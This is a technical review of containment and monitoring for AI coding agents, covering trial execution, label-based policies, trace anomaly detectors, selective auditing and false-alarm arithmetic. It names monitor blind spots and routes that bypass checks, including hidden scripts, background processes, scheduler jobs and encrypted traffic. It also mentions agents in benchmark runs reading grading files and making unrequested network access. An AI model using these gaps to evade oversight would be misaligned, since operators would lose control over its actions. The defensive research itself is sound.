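When a monitor blocks a forbidden operation, it doesn't undo what the command has already done. If a script rewrites 30 files and then tries to upload a secret, the connection will fail, but the files will stay changed. Checking the command's text beforehand doesn't reliably prevent this, because the text often doesn't show what the command will do.

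Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, give the example of a user who asks a language model for a script that empties its own folder. The model writes `delete.sh`, which contains one line:

```
rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*
```

The inner part is supposed to move to the script's folder and print its path, so that `rm` deletes everything under that path. This works if the user types `./delete.sh`. If the user types `sh delete.sh`, the script's name contains no slash, so the shell tries to move to a folder called `delete.sh`. That folder doesn't exist, so the inner part prints nothing. `rm` then runs on the path `/*` and deletes every file on the machine that the user has permission to delete.

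Running such a command is the surest way to find out what it does, so several systems run it on trial. They give the command a private view of the disk, hold back its outgoing requests, and record what it does. They then either commit the changes, making them real, or discard them.

### A private layer over the real files

Copying a whole disk for every command would be far too slow, but Linux's OverlayFS copies only the files a program changes. It presents two directories, called layers, as one. The lower layer holds the real files, which the program can't alter, and the upper layer starts out empty. When the program reads a file it hasn't changed, the contents come from the lower layer. When it changes a file, the kernel copies the file to the upper layer and changes the copy. When it deletes a file, the kernel puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer, which hides the real file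 from the program.

After the run, the upper layer contains only the command's changes. Deleting that layer discards them, while committing them means moving the new versions over the real files and deleting every real file that has a whiteout.

Lamprou and colleagues built a command called `try` that does this without administrator rights. A user who types `try sh delete.sh` sees a list of changes, starting with the deletion of `/home` and `/etc`, and can then reject them. On five scripts written by ChatGPT, `try` took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long as normal execution. The slowdown was much greater for very short commands. One test with the `patch` command took 83 times as long, probably because setting up the layer took longer than the work itself. The developers designed `try` to guard against accidents, not against programs that deliberately work around it.

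The idea is older than AI agents. Sistla and colleagues cite systems from 2003 and 2006 that ran untrusted operations speculatively and kept only the safe effects. Mbox, which Kim and Zeldovich presented in *Practical and effective sandboxing for non-root users*, also layers a sandbox's files over the real ones and lets the user choose which changes to keep. A person can make these choices for an occasional installation, but an agent may run hundreds of commands in a task, so newer systems make most of them by policy.

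### How Tether judges a trial run

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command in a disposable OverlayFS layer while `strace` records the system calls.
2. A local proxy holds each outgoing request. Tether checks everything the command has done so far against the policy, then forwards the request or drops it.
3. Tether translates the trace into a short list of abstract actions, such as `copy` or `uploadNet`, and checks each one.
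4. If the policy allows them all, Tether commits the file changes. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether chooses among 11 kinds of abstract action by tracking which files each process has read. When a process writes to a file, Tether records a `write` if the process has read no other files, a `copy` if it has read one, and a `concatenate` if it has read several. Tether counts printed output as a `read` by the agent, because the harness will add it to the conversation.

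In the paper's main example, an agent may read a company's server inventory but must not send it to GitHub. It may send GitHub a status report. The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Abstract action | Label of the report beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` to GitHub with `curl` | `uploadNet` | Public | Allowed |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | `copy` | Public | Allowed |
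| Upload `report.txt` to GitHub with `curl` | `uploadNet` | Sensitive | Denied |

Tether can treat the identical first and third commands differently because it keeps a state that persists between commands. The state has three parts:

- *T*, the context taint, is the label of the data that has entered the agent's conversation.
- *P* is the agent's privilege level, either ordinary user or administrator.
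- *σ* maps each file and network address to its labels.

Confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A separate scale marks data as Trusted or Untrusted. Each abstract action updates the state by a fixed rule. Simplified to the contents of files, two of the rules are:

```
read(r):     new T    = T ⊔ σ(r)
copy(s, d):  new σ(d) = σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)
```

The symbol ⊔ gives the stricter of two labels, and loc(d) is a label that the operator can attach to the folder containing d. In the example, σ(`servers.csv`) is Sensitive and the folder's label is Public, so the report becomes Sensitive. *T* doesn't change, because the copy printed nothing and so no data from it reached the agent. If the agent had printed the inventory instead, *T* would have become Sensitive, and the full policy would have blocked the agent from sending anything to GitHub.

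Keeping the agent's label separate from the files' labels avoids some of the over-marking that affects ActPlane. The agent can move a sensitive file without losing network access. The copy rule also replaces the destination file's old label, so copying a public file over the report makes the report Public again.

Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, whose rules search a log of past events. In Dogwood, a rule that recognises one copy misses a secret that has been copied twice, so longer chains need more patterns. With *m* ways of copying a file, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes m + m² + … + m^k patterns. For three ways of copying and chains of up to four copies, that is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns. A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the inventory was read, but it would also block unrelated reports. Tether needs only one rule because the label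 carries over whenever a file is copied.

The drawback is that Tether deliberately overestimates the flow of data, so it counts any file that a process reads as a possible source of whatever the process later writes or prints. For example, a search with `grep -r /` opens every file it can on the machine, so Tether has to treat the secret ones as seen by the agent, even if the search matched nothing in them.

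### What the proofs cover

Operators write Tether's policies in a small language built inside Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. One set of proofs about the policy language shows that adding a permissive rule can't override a denial, that no other rule can bypass a policy the operator has marked as required, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. It also shows that a denied action leaves the labels and privilege level unchanged.

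The other proofs concern the particular policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, which has 24 rules. They proved seven guarantees for runs of any length. According to one of them, if a run starts with no Secret data in the agent's context, none ever enters it. The core of the argument is short:

- At the start, *T* is at most Sensitive.
- Only reading a file or receiving network data can change *T*, and either one sets it to the stricter of *T* and the source's label.
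- The policy allows these actions only when the source's label is at most Sensitive.
- The new *T* is therefore also at most Sensitive, and the same reasoning applies to the next action.

A language model helps to write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so a faulty proof doesn't get through.

These guarantees are about abstract actions. If Tether doesn't detect that a program copied a file, the label map is wrong and the proofs no longer describe the machine. The guarantees also depend on the starting labels, so a password file labelled Public gets no protection. The kernel, tracer, file layer and proxy are all part of the trusted computing base. Because Tether checks one run at a time, it is subject to Schneider's limits and can't rule out leaks that only show up when runs are compared.

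The developers tested the translation from system calls to actions on chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew. They carried out each chain with randomly chosen methods, such as pipelines, symbolic links and direct transfers inside the kernel, and compared Tether's label with the correct one. Repeated testing, some of it with an agent instructed to get past the monitor, exposed gaps in the tracing, which the developers then fixed. These tests are useful evidence that the translation is correct, but much weaker than a proof.

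### Tether and a model-based reviewer

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest consists of system administration tasks, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in live environments with several services. The agent did only its main task in harmless runs and also pursued a malicious side task in harmful ones. They rebuilt each environment and replayed the recorded commands one by one. They used the same rules throughout, but set the labels and permitted addresses for each run's main task from its description.

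For comparison, Claude Code's auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewing model, reviewed the same runs once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs flagged, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmful runs blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs flagged, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
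| Auto mode, default rules | 173 (86.9%) | 77 (35.3%) | 142 (97.9%) | 78 (5.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 (82.4%) | 32 (14.7%) | 143 (98.6%) | 23 (1.7%) |

Overall, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and flagged 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Auto mode with its default rules blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and flagged 9.7% of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy, auto mode blocked 89.2% and flagged 3.5%.

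Most of the difference comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena the two monitors performed similarly, and auto mode with Tether's policy flagged a third as many harmless runs as Tether but missed two attacks. Better instructions may not fix some of auto mode's weaknesses. It missed attacks that were hidden inside scripts and not visible in the command line, and it could reach different verdicts on the same run.

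Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, often made while installing a package. Another 7 were connections to addresses not declared in the task. In these 57 cases Tether applied the policy as written, and an operator might well want to be asked. The remaining 17 came from commands such as `grep -r` that opened sensitive files. Since attacks are rare in ordinary use, even a false-positive rate of 4.7% would make most of Tether's blocks false alarms.

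The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether could model. Sistla and colleagues counted a run as in scope if every action ran in the foreground, could be traced, and had a meaning that Tether's abstract actions can express. This excluded runs with background processes or database queries. It also excluded attacks that Tether would have missed because they break no rule about files, privileges or data flow, such as adding malicious code to a file that the agent is supposed to edit.

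Sistla and colleagues excluded a large share of runs from their main test. They report that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgement about content, which no monitor of this kind can make. They don't say clearly whether these are shares of all the runs they could replay or only of those outside the main test. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can detect such activity and block it or ask the user, but it can't determine whether the activity is harmful.

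The developers also refined the policy on benchmark traces by adjusting rules that blocked too much, and they don't describe keeping back any runs for the final test. The false-positive rate may therefore be higher on new work. Replayed agents can't respond to a refusal, so the results don't show how often a blocked agent would have found an acceptable way to finish its task.

It makes sense to use both a content reviewer and a trace monitor because they fail on different attacks. Tether can catch a script that quietly uploads a file, and a model that reads the agent's edits might spot malicious code in a permitted file.

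### When to commit

Tether decides at the end of each command whether to keep its effects. The simplest alternative, described in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025), copies the project folder before a risky command and restores it if the command returns an error code. This cleans up after a half-finished installation, but if a script deletes the wrong files without returning an error, the sandbox keeps the result. A failing test suite also returns an error code, so the sandbox would discard the logs that the agent needs to fix the problem. Yan reports a slowdown of 14.5%, but one installation took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, a slowdown of 39%.

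Some actions look harmless until much later. *Kairos* describes an agent following an online guide to set up a repository. The guide tells it to add a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work. But an attacker wrote this one to steal a private key, and this becomes apparent only when the agent makes a commit, perhaps several commands later.

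Kairos can therefore defer a decision. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and every file change and network request must pass through a monitor outside it. Kairos blocks any effect that a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that control it, such as a destination address, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go there. It holds everything else while the agent carries on. In the example, Kairos holds the new hook, and the agent's next commit runs it. The hook tries to send the key, and Kairos blocks the attempt under its policy. A language model that reviews the held effects discards the hook based on this evidence.

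The way Kairos holds an effect depends on whether the agent needs a result:

- It keeps a file change in an overlay that only the agent can see.
- It holds a request that only reports success, such as posting a message, and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- It decides on a request that fetches information before sending it.

If Kairos discards a held message, it also has to correct the stand-in reply, which stays in the agent's conversation.

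The reviewing model can release only effects that the policy has deferred, and it can't override the policy's refusals. If its answer is unreadable, Kairos refuses the effect. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks, Kairos reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks when no attack was present. A strict version that refused every deferred effect stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of those tasks.

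Holding effects reduced task completion more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. With attacks present, agents under Kairos completed 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for undefended agents. Later steps often depended on an effect Kairos was holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, while those that continued past two or more succeeded at 62%.

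These benchmarks simulate their tools in software, so the researchers connected Kairos through an adapter that gave it the name and arguments of each tool call. The figures for security and completed work come from this setup. At the boundary of a real virtual machine, Kairos would observe only file operations and network requests, which reveal less about what the agent is doing. The researchers measured the delay at that boundary separately, and it was about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

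*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the trial to the whole task. It keeps file changes in a shadow copy and queues messages and other outgoing actions. Before committing these changes and actions, it checks them all together, along with a record of which results each one was based on. Checking them together allows rules about totals. In one test, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed, and Cordon discarded the deletions. A similar limit might have prevented the loss of 48,000 files on the Windows machine, if the harness had run the agent's commands on trial.

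In tests by Chen and colleagues, who developed Cordon, it stopped all 45 risky workflows before they took effect. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 too late to stop them. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon addresses and tested each existing approach on only a few of them, so the results can't be used to rank individual products.

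The rollback test is more informative, because many developers rely on Git to undo an agent's mistakes. Restoring the project with Git after a failed step left a median of 73 differences, because an ordinary Git restore ignores untracked files. Also deleting untracked files removed the differences in most cases, but it didn't restore changed file permissions, and 3 of 15 resumed tasks failed, while all 15 resumed successfully after a Cordon rollback.

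A longer trial leaves more time for the real files to change. If a user edits a file while the agent is working on its private copy, a simple commit will overwrite the user's edit. Cordon locks the affected paths while it commits, but an edit made before then could still conflict with the agent's version. Shorter trials reduce this problem but give a monitor less evidence.

### Effects that nobody can undo

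*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context from the changes the agent has made to the world. A harness can always cut the conversation back to an earlier point, but it can reverse the outside effects of only some actions. Neither step recovers the time and tokens already used.

*Atomix* (2026) handles outside effects according to whether software can delay them, reverse them or do neither. A chat message can wait in a queue until the task passes its checks. A new cloud server has to exist before the agent can use it, but the harness can delete it later. This deletion, which engineers call a compensating action, is only an approximate reversal because the server has already cost money and may have handled requests. A payment or an email to a customer may have no adequate compensation once it has gone out, so the monitor has to allow or block it beforehand.

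Tether's proxy forwards a request as soon as everything up to that point complies with the policy. If a command places an order and then tries to change a protected file, Tether can discard the file changes, but the order has already gone through. Cordon avoids this problem by queuing actions and releasing them only after it has checked the whole task, but it can't hold an order in the queue if the agent needs the order number for its next step.

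A harness that crashes just after sending a payment may also pay twice if it repeats its last step on restarting. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, describes such duplicates as a known failure, and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed. Cordon gives each outgoing action a unique key so that it can detect repeats. After a crash, it resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and it leaves doubtful cases for a person to review.

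### Work that leaves the trial

A file layer captures only changes to files. If a command sends a query to a database server that was already running, the server makes the change in its own files outside the layer, so discarding the trial doesn't undo it. Tether can block connections to databases, and Sistla and colleagues suggest translating queries into abstract actions in future, so that labels could follow individual tables. Until then, an agent whose job is to update a database needs an exception, and the operator must rely on the database's own permissions and backups.

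Background processes cause a similar difficulty. An agent often starts a web server with one command and tests it with the next. Tether pauses any process that is still running when its command ends, then resumes or kills it according to the verdict. But tracing also stops when the command ends, so Tether wouldn't observe what a resumed server did afterwards. The operator can forbid background processes, but that would prevent this common way of working. Tracing the whole container continuously would be a better solution, and Sistla and colleagues propose it as future work.

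Encryption hides the contents of most web requests from a proxy. Tether can still restrict where files are sent, because it tracks which files the process has read and which address it is contacting, but it can't check what the request contains. In the experiments, it decrypted only traffic to simulated services. Kairos decrypts traffic more generally by installing its own certificate in the virtual machine, so that programs trust its proxy as the other end of the connection. Programs that accept only a particular certificate will fail to connect, and the proxy can read every password and key that passes through it.

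Sistla and colleagues also say that `strace` slowed their experiments considerably, though they give no figure. It relies on `ptrace`, so they propose replacing it with the much faster eBPF. An eBPF tracepoint can't refuse a system call, but Tether mostly wouldn't need it to, because the file layer and the proxy already hold the effects until Tether has decided whether to allow them.

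## Detecting unusual behaviour from traces

A written rule catches only the behaviour its author described. Anomaly detection software instead learns what a program normally does and flags anything else. It needs no description of the attack, but it needs a reliable model of normal behaviour, which is hard to get for an agent.

### Learning a program's usual calls

The best-known early method comes from Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They studied programs that run as root, mainly the mail program sendmail, and recorded only which system calls followed which within a short window, ignoring the calls' arguments. Their 112 varied test messages produced over 1.5 million calls but a profile of only about 1,500 entries. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, stored whole sequences of ten calls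 instead.

The idea is easier to follow with sequences of three. Suppose a program that copies a file normally makes these calls:

```
open, read, close, open, write, close
```

Sliding a window of three calls along this trace gives four sequences, which form the program's profile. Now suppose someone alters the program so that it sends the data to another machine:

```
open, read, close, connect, write, close
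```

| Sequence in the new trace | In the profile? |
|---|---|
| open, read, close | Yes |
| read, close, connect | No |
| close, connect, write | No |
| connect, write, close | No |

Only one call has changed, but three of the four sequences are new because they contain `connect`. Hofmeyr and colleagues also measured how far each new sequence was from the closest normal one. Here each differs in one position, so a detector that required two differences would miss the change. With or without that requirement, the detector would miss a run that copied a password file instead of the usual report, because the calls would be in the same order.

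Forrest and colleagues found that between 0.3% and 4.2% of the six-call sequences in their successful sendmail attacks were new. Hofmeyr and colleagues later tested a printing program in daily use at MIT. A profile built from 700 print jobs produced about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Real faults, such as a full disk, caused some of these alarms.

### Why an agent has no stable profile

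Sendmail does one job with fixed code, whereas an agent might compile a C library in one task and analyse a spreadsheet in the next, using a script it has just written. This matters because when Forrest and colleagues compared ordinary programs with the sendmail profile, every harmless program they tried differed from it more than any of the sendmail attacks did. Of the sequences from a web server, 4.8% were not in the profile, as were 32.1% of those from a detailed directory listing.

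A separate profile for each program would help with tools such as Git, but a profile for Python would have to cover every script a model might write. Even the same program behaves differently at different sites. When Hofmeyr and colleagues profiled the same printing program at MIT and the University of New Mexico, the profiles shared only 141 sequences, 29% of one and 40% of the other. An agent often starts each task in a new container with different software, so there may never be enough similar runs to build a profile.

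### Combining kernel traces with application records

A detector can also learn from examples of both attacks and harmless work. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of such examples called ACE (Agent Cross-Layer Evidence). In each of its 4,047 sessions, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked inside Claude Code in a new container. Each session has a trace of system calls and an application record containing the agent's transcript and the list of available tools. The 17 threat models include tampered tools, poisoned files and web pages, and malicious requests from the user.

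King and colleagues tested ten detectors. One was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. It used 86 numbers per session, 57 from the kernel trace and 29 from the application record. The kernel numbers are counts and ratios, such as how many programs started or how many outside addresses the session contacted. Other detectors were language models that read a text version of the evidence.

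The study scores detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To imitate new attacks, King and colleagues left one of seven attack families out of the training data, tested on that family, and repeated this for the other six. These are some of the average scores:

| Detector | Application record | Kernel trace | Both |
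|---|---|---|---|
| Falco, default rules | – | 0.572 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-80B, with 14 examples in its prompt | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Seven of the ten detectors did best with both kinds of evidence, but Llama did much worse when it also read the application record. King and colleagues think it learned details of the training transcripts that didn't carry over to new attacks. New attacks are also harder to detect in general. XGBoost scored 0.988 with both kinds of evidence on attack families it had trained on.

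Falco performed poorly because its default rules are designed for servers that rarely start a shell or read certain system files. Claude Code does both in ordinary work and also writes hidden temporary files. Every session in the collection, harmless or not, set off at least one rule. Counting how many different rules each session set off gives a score of 0.572, only slightly better than guessing.

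The study also tested whether the order of system calls helps. One model was trained only on harmless sessions to predict the next call, much as Forrest and colleagues' method learns from normal runs, and it scored 0.517 on new attack families. Three other models given the individual events scored between 0.553 and 0.578, while a model given a summary of counts scored 0.836. For short and varied agent sessions, counts were much more informative than sequences.

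### Attacks that show up in only one record

The two records are useful for different attacks. These scores are averages over the ten detectors, which had trained on the same types of attack, so they are more favourable than the results on new families:

| Attack | Application record | Kernel trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent leak through a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Manipulated retrieval | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
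| Resource exhaustion | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Manipulated preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In a silent leak, a tool reads a credential and writes it to a log, but its reply shows neither action. The transcript looks normal, while the trace contains both file operations. In manipulated retrieval, a document that the agent looks up changes the text of its answer, but the system calls remain ordinary. Resource exhaustion tends to show up in both the transcript and the trace.

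Many malicious sessions look ordinary by any single count. The median session started seven programs whether it was malicious or harmless, but the 99th percentile was 23,453 programs for malicious sessions and 63 for harmless ones. A detector can easily find a runaway loop from counts, but a theft that needs only two or three extra system calls is much harder to find.

### Weak points in the ACE results

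King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if the sensors had recorded the attack's effect, such as a process opening a credential file and then sending data to a test address. This was true of 1,358 sessions. Another 1,002 sessions contained malicious material that the agent never used, and they counted these as harmless. They left out 396 sessions in which the agent used the material but the expected effect didn't appear.

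These labels avoid marking a session as malicious because of an attack that did nothing. They also limit the test to attacks that left evidence in the records given to the detectors. Some attacks, such as a tool that returns false results, leave none, and ACE can't be used to measure how often a detector would miss them. Leaving out the 396 sessions matters less. When King and colleagues counted them as malicious, no trained detector's score fell by more than 0.045.

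The Llama result needs more caution. When King and colleagues hid most network addresses and temporary file names from the detector in both training and testing, its score fell from 0.922 to 0.759. The staged attacks sent data to addresses reserved for documentation, which a real attacker wouldn't use, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the test set-up. But an unfamiliar address is also real evidence of a leak, so the fall doesn't show how much of the original score came from recognising the set-up.

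A detector can also learn patterns specific to one harness. King and colleagues recorded 592 sessions with a different model in a simple harness of their own. XGBoost still scored 0.842 with both kinds of evidence, but another detector, TabPFN, scored only 0.662. They traced the problem to one feature, the number of temporary files, because Claude Code always creates some and the other harness often creates none.

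All the detectors scored sessions that had already ended. The results therefore don't show whether a detector could recognise an attack from the first half of a session, while there was still time to stop it.

### Comparing an agent's runs with one another

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs the same task several times and compares the runs, which avoids the need for a general profile. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and reduces each trace to counts of the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the hosts it contacted. It then converts the counts into proportions, so a run that does everything twice as often looks the same.

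For each type of resource, the similarity of two runs is the sum of the smaller proportions divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose run A contacts one service ten times and another twice, while run B contacts each six times:

| | Run A | Run B | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First service | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Second service | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Sum | | | 2/3 | 4/3 |

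The similarity for hosts is (2/3) ÷ (4/3) = 0.5. AgentSpy averages this figure with those for commands and files.

Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models in OpenAI's Codex harness. With GPT-5.6-terra, the average similarity was 0.60 for three runs of one task and 0.30 for sets that mixed in runs of another task. Across all three models, the runs in the unmixed set were more similar to each other in 92.2% of comparisons. This was a fairly easy test, because the other task was always the one whose instructions differed most.

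The reports revealed more when people read them. There were 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests, which check only the final result. In 16 of these, the reviewers found activity unrelated to the task that the tests had missed, such as unrequested network access or reading the files used for grading.

A harmless run can have a low similarity to other runs of the same task. When an agent had to find fake entries in a bibliography, its third run differed from the others mostly because it tried ordinary web searches after another lookup failed. Comparing runs can also miss an attack that happens every time, since a poisoned package that steals a password on every run would make the runs more alike. Running a task three times triples the cost, and an operator can't safely repeat a task that sends real emails or payments.

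AgentSpy has a separate security check that uses Falco with custom rules instead of the default ones. The rules flag actions such as reading a private key or contacting a host that isn't on the task's list. They caught 14 of 18 attacks and raised no alarms in 32 runs without an attack, so Falco can work well with agents if its rules suit them. All four misses came from a script that added a malicious address to a project's Git settings, which were inside the folder where the agent was allowed to write. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the 32 runs came from only five tasks, and even if they were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 9%.

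### Choosing which actions a language model audits

A language model can judge an action in context, but checking every action is slow and expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) proposes selecting the actions worth checking with rules that take little compute. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing certain words. Others match a sequence, such as an agent receiving sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule matches, the system holds the action while an auditing model reads the task and the agent's recent history. The system flags the run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones.

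Another model writes the rules and the auditor's instructions, then revises them after studying missed attacks and false alarms. The system keeps a revision only if it improves this score:

J = recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens used ÷ tokens used at the start)

After five rounds, the system flagged 95% of the harmful training runs (its recall) and 7.5% of the safe ones. Its token use had fallen from 34,300 to 15,700 per run, a ratio of 0.458. The score therefore rose from 0.325 to 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 0.458 ≈ 0.829.

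Zhang and colleagues then replayed 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks that the system hadn't seen, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the auditor:

| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Audit selected actions, original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Audit selected actions, revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

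The revised rules cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but missed more attacks. The model caught ten harmful runs only when it audited every action. In five of them, the rules had skipped the important action, including two mouse clicks that the log recorded without the button's name. In the other five, the model checked the right action but judged it too mildly.

The evidence for fewer false alarms is weak. The test had only 68 safe runs, so the difference is 4 false alarms against 8. On a separate validation set, the revised rules flagged 24.2% of the safe runs, twice as many as the original rules did. The detection figure is also questionable, because Anthropic's safety filters sometimes refused to process an audit and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Of the 59 harmful runs that the system flagged with the revised rules, 14 were flagged only because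 of a refusal.

### When harmful tasks are rare

These tests contain far more attacks than ordinary work does. More than half of Zhang and colleagues' test runs were harmful. In normal use the proportion could be tiny, in which case a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose 10 of an organisation's 100,000 agent tasks are harmful. A detector catches all 10 and wrongly flags 4.7% of the harmless ones, the rate Tether reached on recorded runs:

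- Real alarms: 10 × 100% = 10
- False alarms: 99,990 × 4.7% ≈ 4,700
- Share of alarms that are real: 10 ÷ 4,710, or about 1 in 470

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. Recall is already perfect, so it can't be improved.

The same calculation for other detectors gives these results, assuming that their test rates would hold in ordinary use:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms |
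|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 11,800 | 1 in 1,450 |
| Auditing selected actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 5,900 | 1 in 810 |
| XGBoost with a strict threshold | 86.2% | 0.88% | 880 | 1 in 100 |

The XGBoost figures come from King and colleagues' sessions with tampered tools, and the detector had been trained on similar attacks. A detector with a good AUROC can still catch few attacks at a strict threshold. On the same sessions, the Qwen3-80B detector caught 73.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 7.3%. When King and colleagues required a false-positive rate below 5%, it caught only 0.7% of attacks, because it had given so many sessions the same score.

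Rates from one test may not carry over to other work. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined eleven studies of agent detectors. Six reported no test of how well their detector transferred to another benchmark, and five reported only a partial test. False-positive rates can also be far higher than 4.7%. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

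Comparing a false-alarm rate per action with a rate per task also requires a conversion. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of actions and a task has 50 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%, assuming the errors are independent.

The share of alarms that are real depends as much on the proportion of harmful tasks as on the detector. At the same 4.7% false-alarm rate, about one alarm in six would be real if 1 task in 100 were harmful, perhaps because the agents constantly read messages from strangers.

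### Blocking, asking and logging

With 470 false alarms for each real one, automatic blocking makes sense only if one attack would do more harm than 470 wrongful blocks. That is plausible when the monitor refuses a single upload and the agent can finish its task another way, but much less so when the monitor kills a job that has run for six hours. Blocking is therefore better suited to narrow rules on dangerous actions, such as reading a private key, than to a general score for unusual behaviour.

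A person who spent two minutes on each of the 4,710 alarms would work for 157 hours to find ten harmful tasks. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests in a row may well approve the next one without reading it. A second automated check could reduce the load. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, the reviewer would get about 244 cases, 9 of them real. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both react to the same unusual but harmless commands.

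Logging an alarm doesn't interrupt the agent, so a monitor that only logs can have a much higher false-positive rate. Reviewers can start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time, and the trace is there if someone finds a problem later. Logging also suits detectors that need a complete session, such as those tested on ACE. But if a reviewer discovers the next morning that an agent leaked a password, all anyone can do is change it and find out who has used it.

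## How much of an agent's activity a monitor sees

The detection rates in tests such as ACE apply only to activity that reaches the detector. Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that pass through a point where a monitor can check them, and detection is the share of those actions that the monitor classifies correctly. A monitor on the connection between an agent and its outside tools might classify every request correctly and still miss a background script that deletes files, because the deletion never passes through that connection.

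Incomplete coverage limits what better detection can achieve. If half of an agent's harmful actions pass through the checkpoint and the monitor detects 90% of those, it catches 45% overall, while a perfect detector at the same checkpoint would catch only 50%.

### Fifteen routes and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, present a method for measuring coverage. They list 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, and eight placements for a control:

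- no control at all
- three versions of a gateway, which is a proxy between the harness and its tool servers (separate programs that offer tools to the agent)
- three controls inside the harness
- one control in the kernel

For each route, they worked out whether the action would cross the control. These are the results for four of the placements:

| Route | Basic gateway | Gateway for all tool servers | Harness permissions | Kernel |
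|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the harness itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Program started by a tool call | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Request to a local helper service | No | No | No | Yes |
| Remote tool server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local tool server, through standard input and output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
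| Local tool server, through another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that calls another tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job given to a scheduler or system service | No | No | No | Depends |
| Background process that outlives its tool call | No | No | No | Yes |
| Harness acting on model output without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
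| Other requests to a tool server, such as reading a document | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

"Blocked" means something other than the policy stops the action, in this case a firewall that refuses all other outgoing connections. "Depends" means the answer varies with how the operator has connected the parts.

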